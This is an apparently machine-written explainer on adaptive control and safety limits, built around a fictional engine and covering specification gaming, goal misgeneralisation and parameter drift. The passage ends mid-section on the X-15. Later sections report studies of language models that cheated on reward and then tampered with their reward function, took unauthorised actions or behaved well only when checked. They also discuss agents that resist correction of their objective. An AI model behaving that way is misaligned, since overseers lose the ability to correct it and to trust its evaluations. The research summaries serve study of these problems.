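# Adaptive controllers and unsafe optimisation: how an objective comes to override a safety limit, and how to keep the limit separate

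## Adaptive controllers, objectives and limits: the engine example

An adaptive controller changes its own settings, or its learned policy, using measurements taken while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the early interest to aircraft autopilots in the 1950s. High-performance aircraft fly in such varied conditions that a controller with fixed settings could confine them to a small part of their flight envelope, so engineers looked for controllers that would retune themselves in flight.

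The changes serve an objective, the quantity that the designers built the controller to raise or lower. An objective that leaves out something important can lead the controller to cause damage. If the objective is the value of an engine's output, the controller will raise the engine's speed as long as doing so increases that value, which may still be rising at a speed that breaks the rotor. A safety limit is a bound on a physical quantity, such as shaft speed, that must hold whatever the effect on the objective.

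### The feedback loop

Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* give the standard names for the parts of a control system. The plant is the machine being controlled. Sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators act on the machine, and the controller uses a rule called the control law to turn sensor signals into commands for the actuators. These parts form a loop because each action changes the next measurement.

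The classic case is the speed governor of a steam engine. In the late 1780s, James Watt and Matthew Boulton adapted a flyball device that Thomas Mead had patented in 1787 to regulate the engine's speed as its load changed. The textbook chapter *Historical Introduction* describes two heavy balls that spin with the engine shaft. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and pull a lever that closes the steam valve. When it runs too slowly, they drop back and the valve opens. A single linkage acts as sensor, controller and actuator. Engineers began to treat these as distinct elements, each of which could have its own source of power, only from about 1900.

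Watt's governor uses what engineers now call proportional control, in which the correction grows in proportion to the speed error. The ratio of correction to error is the gain. In the idealised algebra of the Illinois notes, a very large gain makes the machine follow its target almost perfectly and cancels disturbances. In practice, early governors tended to "hunt", swinging above and below the right speed before they settled, and some made the engine unstable. James Clerk Maxwell worked out conditions for stability in 1868, when England already had more than 75,000 governors. Engineers therefore have to choose the gain carefully, and a gain that suits an engine under one load may work badly after the engine wears or its duty changes.

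### What makes a controller adaptive

One answer is to let the controller choose. Annaswamy and Fradkov quote Drenick and Shahbender's 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Three families of methods fit that definition, and they differ widely in how much they can alter.

**Self-tuned gains.** The ordinary feedback loop stays in place, and a slower outer loop adjusts its settings. An early version is the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958:

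dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the setting, such as a gain, e is the difference between the machine's output and the desired output, and k sets the pace of adjustment. The last factor measures how the error responds to a small change in the setting. If the error is positive and a higher gain would increase it, the rule lowers the gain. The rule thus moves the setting in the direction that reduces the squared error. Later designs replaced it with rules that have better stability guarantees, but Annaswamy and Fradkov find that adaptive control still uses the same main idea.

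**Online search for a best operating point.** A self-tuning governor has to be given the right speed, but extremum seeking can find it without a model of the machine. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, compares the method to a cook who adds a little salt, tastes, and adds a little more. The controller adds a small regular wobble to its input and measures how performance changes. Suppose the input is x + a sin ωt, where a is the size of the wobble, and performance is an unknown function h of the input. For a small wobble, performance varies by roughly a · h′(x) · sin ωt, where h′(x) is the slope of the performance curve at x. Multiplying that variation by sin ωt and averaging over a cycle gives a · h′(x)/2, which has the same sign as the slope. If the result is positive, performance improves as x increases, so the controller raises x. If it is negative, the controller lowers x.

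The French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed such a scheme for electric railways in 1922. *On the Design and Analysis of Multivariable Extremum Seeking Control* (2021) cites Draper and Li's 1951 work, whose title includes "an application to the internal combustion engine". For decades the method worked without much theory behind it. In 2000 Krstic and Wang proved that, under stated assumptions, the search converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum that the designer can make as small as desired. This does not guarantee safety, because the optimum is the peak of the measured performance curve, which may lie beyond a safety limit.

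**Reinforcement learning.** Here the controller can learn a whole way of behaving. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the cycle. At each step the controller, which this literature calls the agent, receives a state (for an engine, perhaps the speed and the load). It picks an action, such as a torque command. It then receives a reward, which is a number scoring the result, and the next state. The policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and in modern systems it is often a neural network with a great many adjustable weights. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

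G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 80 per step gives a return of 800. A loss fifty steps ahead is weighted at about 0.5% of its size, so slow damage can have almost no effect on the return, even when the designers included it.

Reinforcement learning is closely linked to older control theory. Annaswamy and Fradkov point to a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues whose title describes it as "direct adaptive optimal control". They also recall Feldbaum's 1960 observation that when a machine's behaviour is uncertain, its controller must probe the machine to learn about it but also be cautious enough to keep it stable, and that these two jobs conflict. In reinforcement learning, the same conflict is called exploration versus exploitation. On a real machine, exploration means trying actions whose results nobody has yet seen. Bista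 gives this as a major reason for training in simulation and for adding safety filters, which replace an unsafe command with a safe one before it reaches the machine.

### The engine

A single fictional engine can carry most of the reasoning about objectives and limits. Its speed n is a fraction of rated speed, so n = 1 is the speed on the nameplate. The value of running it, in arbitrary units of money per hour, is

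V(n) = 100n − 20n³

The first term is useful output, which is proportional to speed. The second is running cost, which rises with the cube of speed, much as the power drawn by a fan or pump does. At rated speed the value is 80, and at 90% of rated speed it is about 75.4. The formula peaks at a speed above the safety limit and contains no term for the rotor's strength.

The rotor obeys

3 dn/dt = q − l

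with time in seconds, driving torque q and load torque l, both as fractions of rated torque. When the two torques match, speed holds steady. When the load falls away and the drive does not, the rotor accelerates. The 3 is the rotor's time constant in seconds: at full drive and no load, the engine would go from rated speed to double that speed in three seconds. The figure is realistic for a steam turbine. Weaver, in *Reliable Overspeed Protection for Industrial Drive Turbines*, puts most turbine rotors between 2 and 8 seconds, with an occasional one as fast as 0.5 or as slow as 10. It also leaves very little time. After a sudden loss of all load with the drive unchanged, this engine climbs from rated speed to 10 per cent above it in 0.3 seconds, far too quickly for an operator to step in.

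The controller must keep the engine at or below the operating limit of 1.05. If the engine reaches the shutdown speed of 1.10, an independent trip stops it. The trip has its own sensors and logic, and the controller cannot adjust it. Both speeds resemble industrial practice. Steam turbines that drive other machinery typically run at 70 to 105 per cent of rated speed, and Weaver reports that engineers generally set overspeed trips at about 110 per cent. But all the engine's figures are illustrative, and nobody should copy them, because a real limit has to come from the stress analysis and test record of the machine it protects.

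Excessive speed is dangerous because it stresses the rotor. Each piece of a spinning disc tends to fly off in a straight line, and the metal around it has to pull it inwards. The force needed, and with it the stress in the metal, grows with the square of the rotation rate, as Ramsay (2017) notes for the discs that carry turbine blades. A small increase in speed therefore raises the stress by a larger proportion. Compared with its value at rated speed, stress is about 10 per cent higher at the engine's operating limit, 21 per cent higher at the shutdown speed, and 56 per cent higher at 125 per cent of rated speed, which Weaver gives as a usual ceiling for the worst excursion in an emergency.

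Weaver describes large blades or sections of wheel going through the casing wall when a rotor fails, endangering anyone nearby. Ramsay adds that the surrounding structure is often too weak to hold the fragments of a burst disc. Regulators therefore require rotors to withstand more than their maximum permissible speed. In 2011 the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, raised the requirement for most aircraft-engine ratings from 115 to 120 per cent of that speed. Because stress rises with the square of speed, the change raised the stress that a rotor must survive from 32 to 44 per cent above its value at maximum permissible speed.

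### The score, the settings and the limit

People who discuss adaptive controllers often confuse the controller's objective, what it can adjust, and what must stay true regardless. In the engine example, these three differ as follows.

| Type of controller | What it adjusts | What it is scored on | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning governor | The gain | Squared speed error (lower is better) | n ≤ 1.05 |
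| Extremum seeker | The target speed | Measured value V (higher is better) | n ≤ 1.05 |
| Reinforcement learner | The weights of its policy | Return, the discounted sum of V (higher is better) | n ≤ 1.05 |

The last column never changes. The limit belongs to the rotor, and the rotor is the same whichever controller drives it.

Mixing up the columns leads to real mistakes. A reviewer may hear that a controller adjusts nothing but one gain, and take that as an assurance about speed. Suppose the governor sets torque by the rule q = 1 + g(1 − n), where g is the gain, and suppose the engine is at rated speed and full load when the load disconnects. Speed rises until the governor has cut the torque to zero, which happens at n = 1 + 1/g. With a gain of 20 the engine settles at 1.05, exactly on its operating limit. With a gain of 10 it heads for 1.10, the shutdown speed. The objective is the same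 in both cases and nobody has touched the limit, yet the change of gain alone decides whether the engine respects it. (The sum assumes a valve that responds instantly; a slower valve would let the speed go higher.)

The opposite mistake is to check the settings but not the objective. A well-tuned extremum seeker can still push the engine past the 1.05 limit if its objective rewards the extra speed. Its probing can also break the limit. If it holds an average speed of 1.045 and varies the speed by 0.01 either side, the engine exceeds the limit once in every cycle, even though the average stays below it.

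### Proxies and specification gaming

An engine's owner wants useful work over many years, at a reasonable cost, from a machine that does not injure anyone. V is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, used as all or part of the objective. The risk comes from differences between the proxy and the purpose, but some proxy is nearly always necessary because a controller can only work on quantities that a sensor or a calculation supplies.

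When a controller scores well through that gap, the result is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking is fairly hard, and the arm instead learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. In another example, the designers of a boat-racing agent added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

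The learning algorithm worked correctly in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues place the cause in the specification, and they point out that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A reward that produced good behaviour can therefore produce bad behaviour after an upgrade to the controller's optimiser, even if the reward is unchanged.

An engine that overspeeds because V rewards it fits the definition, even though the loophole is simple. The controller follows the formula but defeats the engine's purpose. A natural repair is to add a penalty to the objective for crossing the limit. Bista discusses a network of drones whose reward includes penalties for collisions and other violations, and warns that the learned policy may still break the constraints if those penalties are too weak. A penalty is still part of the score, so other gains can outweigh it.

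### The order of the work

Anyone designing or approving such a controller does best to work in a set order, because early decisions shape later ones. The first step is to find out what can change while the machine runs, since a controller that retunes one gain needs different safeguards from one that rewrites its policy. The second is to bound the tuning so that no setting can reach a value like the gain of 10 above. The third is to write the objective and check it for loopholes before an optimiser runs on it. The next is to decide whether the safety limit goes inside or outside the objective, and to protect the limit and the sensors it relies on from the controller and from anyone else who might alter them. After that, named people need to be given authority over the limit, with agreement on what evidence they need before they change it. The last step is to test the whole arrangement in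 stages, starting where an overspeed can do no harm.

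## Finding out which part of the controller can change

Suppose the engine now runs faster than it did when it was delivered, and the operators say the controller has drifted. "Drift" can describe at least five different events, and the objective changes in only two of them. The repairs differ too, since retuning a gain does nothing if someone has rewritten the objective. Before the controller enters service, whoever approves it should ask which of the five events could happen to it and which records would show that one had happened.

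| What happens | On the engine | Does the objective change? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned parameters move (parameter drift) | The governor's gain sinks from 20 to 10 | No | A log of the parameters |
| Engineers refit a learned objective | New operator judgements move the best speed from 1.00 to 1.29 | Yes, although nobody edits it | Dated copies of the learned objective, with the data behind each |
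| A trained policy pursues another aim (goal misgeneralisation) | The policy holds torque steady when it should hold speed | No | Behaviour under changed conditions |
| Wear or prices change what the objective stands for | Fuel gets cheaper, and the best speed moves from 0.91 to 1.29 | No, but it now favours different behaviour | Price and maintenance records, beside an unchanged stored copy |
| Someone or something edits the objective | The 20 in V becomes 10, and the best speed moves from 1.29 to 1.83 | Yes | A stored copy of the objective, compared with the one in use |

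The governor in the first row still works to reduce squared speed error, but at 60 per cent load the engine settles at a speed of 1.02 with a gain of 20 and 1.04 with a gain of 10. A log of the gain would show it falling.

The quickest first check is to compare V with its stored copy, which takes seconds because V has only two coefficients. If they differ, somebody has edited or refitted the objective. If they match, the next step is to check the parameter log for changes. If neither the objective nor the parameters have changed, the cause is probably outside the controller, in the load, the fuel price or the state of the machine. The parameter log is much less useful for a reinforcement learner that keeps learning in service, because its weights change every day. Engineers have to repeat a fixed set of behavioural tests after each update instead.

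*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates three things people call the objective. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they build the system with, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Edits and refits change the design objective. Wear and price changes create a gap between the design objective and the ideal one, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design objective and the revealed one.

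### When the objective is itself learned

Writing a formula such as V can be harder than recognising good running. Designers may instead use people's judgements or demonstrations to train a reward model, a learned function that estimates how good a result is, and have the controller maximise that estimate. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, observe that the problem of faulty specifications would disappear if such a model matched what people want, but warn that a controller can still exploit a model that is slightly wrong where the model had too little feedback.

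Many reward models can fit the same small set of judgements. Shah and colleagues give a toy example in which an assistant learns to book flights by watching the choices of a user, Alice. Her true weights are −5 for a stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of cost. In both training examples, she takes the only non-stop flight on offer. Weights of −5, +2 and +1 predict those choices equally well, but an assistant that learns these weights books her an expensive night flight, the worst option in the test.

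The same can happen with engine speed. Suppose the reward model has the form an − bn³, where n is the speed, and the operators have compared only two speeds, 0.90 and 1.00, and prefer 1.00. Their preference requires only that 0.1a exceed 0.271b, so a/b must be more than 2.71. The model's best speed is √(a/(3b)), which is 1.00 if a/b is 3 and 1.29 if a/b is 5. Both ratios agree with every judgement the operators made. A routine refit on another month of similar data could move the controller from one ratio to the other, which would change its objective without changing its software.

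Reviewers should therefore plot the old and new models against speed before the new one goes live. Better-chosen judgements also help. If the operators add that they prefer 1.00 to 1.10, then a/b must be below 3.31 and the best speed cannot exceed about 1.05. They need not run the engine at 1.10 to make this comparison. Leike and colleagues suggest asking people about hypothetical situations that the controller has never visited. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping every model that fits the data and referring the decision to a person wherever the models give different answers. With only the first comparison, the models differ on whether to exceed 1.00, so the controller would have to refer that decision to a person first. However, a system that waits until all its models give the same answer may be too cautious to be useful.

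A better controller does not make up for a poor reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using learned predictions of what its actions will do and a learned estimate of reward. Better predictions would normally reduce the agent's mistakes, but if the reward estimate is biased, they let it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An engine controller with a crude model of the rotor might only fluctuate around 1.29, while one with an accurate model would reach 1.29 and stay there.

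### A sound objective and a policy with another aim

A controller can also go wrong when its objective is right and nothing inside it has changed. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

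Two of their other games gave similar results. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and they trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents took detours to collect keys they could never use.

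For an engine version, suppose the designers have dropped V and reward the controller for keeping speed close to 1.00, which is a sound objective. They train it in simulation at full load, with a steam supply whose pressure varies. Under those conditions, holding speed at 1.00 and holding torque at its rated value have the same effect. The policy learns to hold torque and trims the valve skilfully as the pressure changes. Then the load falls by 5 per cent. The policy goes on holding torque, and the engine reaches its operating limit after three seconds and its shutdown speed after six. The parameter log and the stored objective would not reveal the fault, because neither has changed.

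The controller's score gives some indication of the cause. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system gaming a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas one that misgeneralises scores poorly. The torque-holding policy, for example, loses reward as the speed climbs. If the score rises while the engine overspeeds, the objective is more likely to be the cause.

Looking inside the network is less reliable. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two learned parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Across 950 images from the game, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest near the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it. A reviewer who relied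 on the critic's estimates to predict where the policy was heading would have been wrong.

Variety in training is the best-supported remedy. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun results. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. But agents that looked for cheese in a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region, so it isn't safe to copy a fixed percentage of varied training from one system to another. The designers must also think of varying the load, and Shah and colleagues regard anticipating every relevant kind of variation as the core difficulty.

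A controller that keeps learning in service can sometimes correct itself, but it may do permanent damage first. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to learn in the test levels, without any reward information there. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which regrow faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously, and nobody reset the world. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Then it became good enough to fell nearly every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long period before it learned to cut sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently. An engine controller that learns by damaging its rotor likewise cannot undo the damage by learning from it.

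These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they give little idea of how often. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. Loss of ability is a separate problem and usually easier to spot. When Leike and colleagues shifted a bridge over lava by one cell, their two agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in a game where reaching the goal earned +50. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Operators would soon notice an engine policy that failed like that, because it would hunt or stick, but a policy that competently held the wrong quantity would seem to work normally until the load changed.

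### When prices or the machine change

An objective can also stay the same while conditions change. Suppose that fuel was expensive when the engine was new, so that running cost was 40n³ and value peaked at a speed of 0.91. The controller calculates value from the current fuel price. If the price then halves, value becomes 100n − 20n³, which peaks at 1.29. The objective is still output less cost, and no setting has changed, but a controller that never came near the limit now drives the engine past it.

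Fixing the coefficient in the software causes a different problem when costs change. If the coefficient in V stays at 20 while the true cost doubles, a move from 1.00 to 1.05 raises V from 80 to 81.8, but the owner's real return falls from 60 to 58.7. Wear can cause the same mismatch by making each hour at high speed more expensive. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the coefficients and check them against bills and maintenance findings.

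Learned policies have a related weakness. Shah and colleagues note that some conditions never vary during training, and that a policy's aim may come to depend on them. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic, when its user usually met her friends in restaurants. It learned to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever she prefers, so it keeps booking them after the pandemic starts. They call for experiments to estimate how many such fixed conditions cause trouble when they change. A controller trained on only one fuel price, or only on new rotors, may have the same weakness.

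### Whether learned cheating spreads

If exploiting a loophole in one task changes how a policy behaves in others, then fixing that task will not undo all the damage. Most of the evidence comes from large language models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

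Cheating during reinforcement learning can have similar effects. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's November 2025 study of production training found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks could become broadly misaligned. In some evaluations it showed sabotage-like behaviour or pretended to share its trainers' aims, though some countermeasures reduced these effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In other simulated tasks, the model then took harmful and unauthorised actions to raise its score, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. But it appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

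The spread seems strongest on tasks similar to the original training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent on coding tasks, which resembled much of the training, and 43 per cent on the rest. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that learned cheating carried over to unseen domains even in fairly weak models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent the spread by first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. This did not protect the model from the wider misalignment.

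How much of this applies to an engine depends on the mechanism. Several studies trace the broad misalignment to personas, internal patterns that correspond to kinds of character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a "toxic persona" pattern controlled the misalignment most strongly, and they restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) linked such patterns to web pages about villains and domination, although training on those pages alone did not reliably cause misalignment. Nadaf blocked a persona structure that predated the harmful training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference. These results come from one 14-billion-parameter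 model, and the block also stopped it learning the narrow task.

A network that reads speed and load and outputs a torque command has never learned to imitate human characters from text, so there is little reason to expect a loophole in its score to make it hostile in general. Two narrower lessons from language models still apply. A trick that works in one operating condition may turn up in others that give the policy similar inputs, and a policy may behave well only while something is checking it. Leike and colleagues saw the second problem in two small agents that had no language. Both took a forbidden short cut when the supervisor who penalised it was absent. If the designers let a language model choose the engine's target speed or rewrite its control code, the findings on language models apply much more directly.

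### Whether a controller would protect its own objective

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. The *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) on that paper lists preserving the objective among these tendencies. A system that can forecast its own future will see that a new objective would change all its later actions, and it will judge those actions by its current objective. For example, an agent that loves books would refuse a change that made it burn them. Omohundro allows three unusual exceptions, which are an objective that refers to its own stored value, an objective so large that deleting unused parts saves resources, and a conflict in which openly adopting a desire to retaliate deters an attacker.

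Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof of this idea. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) goes further by comparing three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves at any time. The engine shows how they differ. A controller that maximises V with no speed limit runs at 1.29 and earns 86.1. Suppose it can now change the 20 in V to 10, after which it would run at 1.83.

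The agent that Everitt and colleagues call realistic predicts the new speed and evaluates it with the present V. V would fall to 60.9, so the agent keeps the present formula. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future with whatever objective it will have by then. The new formula gives 121.7, so it makes the change. It would score even higher with a formula that gives the maximum score whatever happens. If scores run from 0 to 1, that yields 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest return possible. An ignorant agent uses the present V but does not predict that the edit will alter its later actions, so it is indifferent to the edit and may change itself by accident.

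Omohundro's argument therefore holds only for an agent that both foresees the change and judges it by its present objective. Even such an agent may resist correction by the engine's owner. Suppose the owner corrects V by raising the 20 to 33.3, which lowers the best speed to 1.00. By the old V, the correction lowers the engine's value from 86.1 to 80, so the realistic agent has a reason to resist it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that if the objective is supposed to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that stops learning.

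The usual reply to Omohundro is that most controllers never face the choice. The MIT rule calculates a new gain from the speed error and that error's sensitivity to the gain, and a reward model gets new weights when an engineer runs the fitting program. Neither procedure involves predicting how well the changed controller would meet the old objective. Everitt and colleagues do not count the ordinary updates of standard learning algorithms as self-modification, and they exclude changes made by other people.

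An experiment by Leike and colleagues shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its update rule. The agent could collect gold worth 50 points and, on the way, drink whisky worth 5, after which most of its moves would be random. The reward was the same under both update rules tested, but the agent drank the whisky under Q-learning and learned to walk around it under Sarsa. Q-learning values a situation as though the agent will act perfectly from then on, while Sarsa takes account of how the agent really behaves, including its random moves.

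A governor, an extremum seeker or an ordinary reinforcement learner will therefore not protect its objective from a bad edit or a careless refit. A planner that can predict changes to its own code might, but it would protect a wrong formula as well as a right one. In either case, the reference copy of the objective should be kept outside the controller by a named person who compares it with the one in use.

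## Keeping self-tuned parameters from drifting

Checking the objective against a stored copy does not reveal parameter drift, because the tuning rule is still working to reduce its measured error, as its designers intended. Meanwhile, the settings gradually move towards values that make the machine unstable. The usual cause is a small error that no setting can remove, such as the offset of a sensor that reads slightly high. The rule keeps adjusting the settings indefinitely because it always measures some error.

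### A gain that climbs for three hours

A machine simpler than the engine is enough to show the process. Its state x should stay at zero, and it obeys

dx/dt = x + u

where u is the command. Without a command the machine runs away from zero, faster the further it has gone. The sensor reads 0.1 too high, so the reading is y = x + 0.1. The controller applies u = −ky and tunes its gain k by the rule dk/dt = 10y². With an accurate sensor this would work well, since any k above 1 brings the machine back to zero, and k stops rising once the error has gone.

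The offset prevents the reading from staying at zero. When y is zero, x is −0.1 and the command is zero, so the machine starts to run away again. Substituting the command into the machine's equation gives dy/dt = (1 − k)y − 0.1. For a slowly changing k above 1, the reading therefore settles at −0.1/(k − 1). The tuning rule becomes dk/dt = 0.1/(k − 1)², whose solution is close to k = 1 + ∛(0.3t), with t in seconds.

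| Time | Gain k | Reading y | True state x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | −0.038 | −0.138 |
| 10 minutes | 6.6 | −0.018 | −0.118 |
| 1 hour | 11.3 | −0.010 | −0.110 |
| 3 hours | 15.8 | −0.007 | −0.107 |

The true state hardly moves after the first ten minutes and never gets closer than 0.1 to its target, so the later increases in gain achieve almost nothing. An operator watching the reading, however, would see steady improvement.

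They would also do no harm if the actuator responded instantly. Suppose instead that the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designers left out of their model. The behaviour of the loop then depends on the roots of

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0

Routh's test, a standard check for growing solutions, shows that for k above 1 the loop is stable only if 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(k − 1), which means k must stay below 16.2. The gain reaches this limit after 15.2³/0.3 seconds, or about 3.25 hours. An oscillation with a period of about 0.7 seconds then builds up over the following minutes. The larger readings raise k faster, and k cannot decrease because y² is never negative.

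The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the offset. Halving the offset to 0.05 increases the time from 3.25 hours to 13, so a better sensor may only delay the failure until after the acceptance test.

### Why the adjustment has no upper bound

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the leading adaptive algorithms of the time all had this weakness. These algorithms tune a controller until the machine's output follows that of a reference model, a set of equations describing the desired response. In the simplest of them, the adjustment law is

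dk/dt = Γ · w(t) · e(t)

k stands for the tuned parameters, w for the measured signals they multiply, e for the difference between actual and desired output, and Γ for a positive adaptation gain. The law resembles the MIT rule but uses a measured signal in place of the error's sensitivity to the parameters. In the example above, w and e are both the reading y, and Γ is 10.

The drift comes from multiplying two signals and then integrating the product. Suppose the error is e = a sin ωt and the signal multiplying it is w = b + c sin ωt. Their product includes ac sin² ωt, which averages ac/2, so the parameter climbs at an average rate of about ac/2 even though the error never exceeds a. The gain of such an operation is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. Here the ratio grows for as long as the signals last, so the gain is infinite. Rohrs and colleagues proved this both for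 the step from error to parameters and for the step from error to the resulting command.

Earlier stability proofs dealt with the unbounded gain by assuming that designers knew the machine's relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros in its transfer function. The relative degree determines how far the machine's response lags behind very fast signals. Designers who knew it could ensure that the controlled machine's phase shift never exceeded 90 degrees, so the size of the gain would not matter. But real machines always have some fast dynamics that the model omits, and these add further lag.

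Instability can then develop through phase or through gain. Instability through phase occurs when the extra lag reaches 180 degrees at some frequency, so that a signal at that frequency reinforces itself each time it goes round the loop. The signal grows in proportion to time until the loop gain passes one, after which every signal grows rapidly. This requires a command or disturbance near that frequency. Instability through gain requires only a persistent error, which can be constant or oscillate at any frequency. The error drives the parameters upwards until the ordinary feedback loop becomes unstable, as in the example.

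Rohrs and colleagues tested both mechanisms in simulation. Their controller treated the machine as a first-order system, but the simulated machine also had two fast poles. Its phase lag reached 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Output and parameters grew steadily, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
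| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability through phase |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle while a parameter drifted, then instability |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Output settled for a long time with an error, then instability |

In another run they gave the machine less well damped fast dynamics and cut the disturbance to 0.1. The parameter drifted more slowly but did not have to go as far to cause instability, so the machine became unstable after about the same time. They found that the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, which agrees with the example. None of the algorithms they analysed could stop the drift at any disturbance frequency they tried.

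They concluded that unless someone fixed this reaction to disturbances, the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". The proof of unbounded gain is firm, but their account of how it leads to instability is partly heuristic, as they acknowledge. That account also relies on the simulations, some of which they had to correct after other researchers found errors.

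Slower tuning does not solve the problem. Reducing the 10 in the example to 1 delays the failure from 3.25 hours to 32.5. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, studied tuning so slow that the machine always settles between adjustments. Drift can occur at arbitrarily small adaptation gains, they found, even when the signals vary enough to reveal every parameter. For a single parameter, their test is the sign of

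Σ |φ(ω)|² · Re H(jω)

where |φ(ω)|² is the signal's energy at frequency ω and H is the machine's response. The real part of H is negative where the lag is between 90 and 270 degrees. If most of the weighted energy lies at such frequencies, the sum is negative and the parameter drifts away. The same controller may therefore be stable under one pattern of load and drift under another.

### The X-15-3 and its proxy for stability

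Honeywell designed the MH-96, an adaptive controller built in about 1960, to keep its gain near the edge of stability. It flew on the third X-15, an American rocket aircraft that climbed out of the atmosphere and glided back. The control surfaces lost almost all their effect in thin air and regained it on the way down, so the aircraft needed very different gains within a few minutes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 set its gain without air measurements. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

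Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky model this logic in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. A filter picks out the part of the controller's output near 0.5 Hz, where they expected instability to show. The gain computer compares the size of that signal with a fixed threshold. It lowers the gain if the signal is above the threshold and raises it otherwise.

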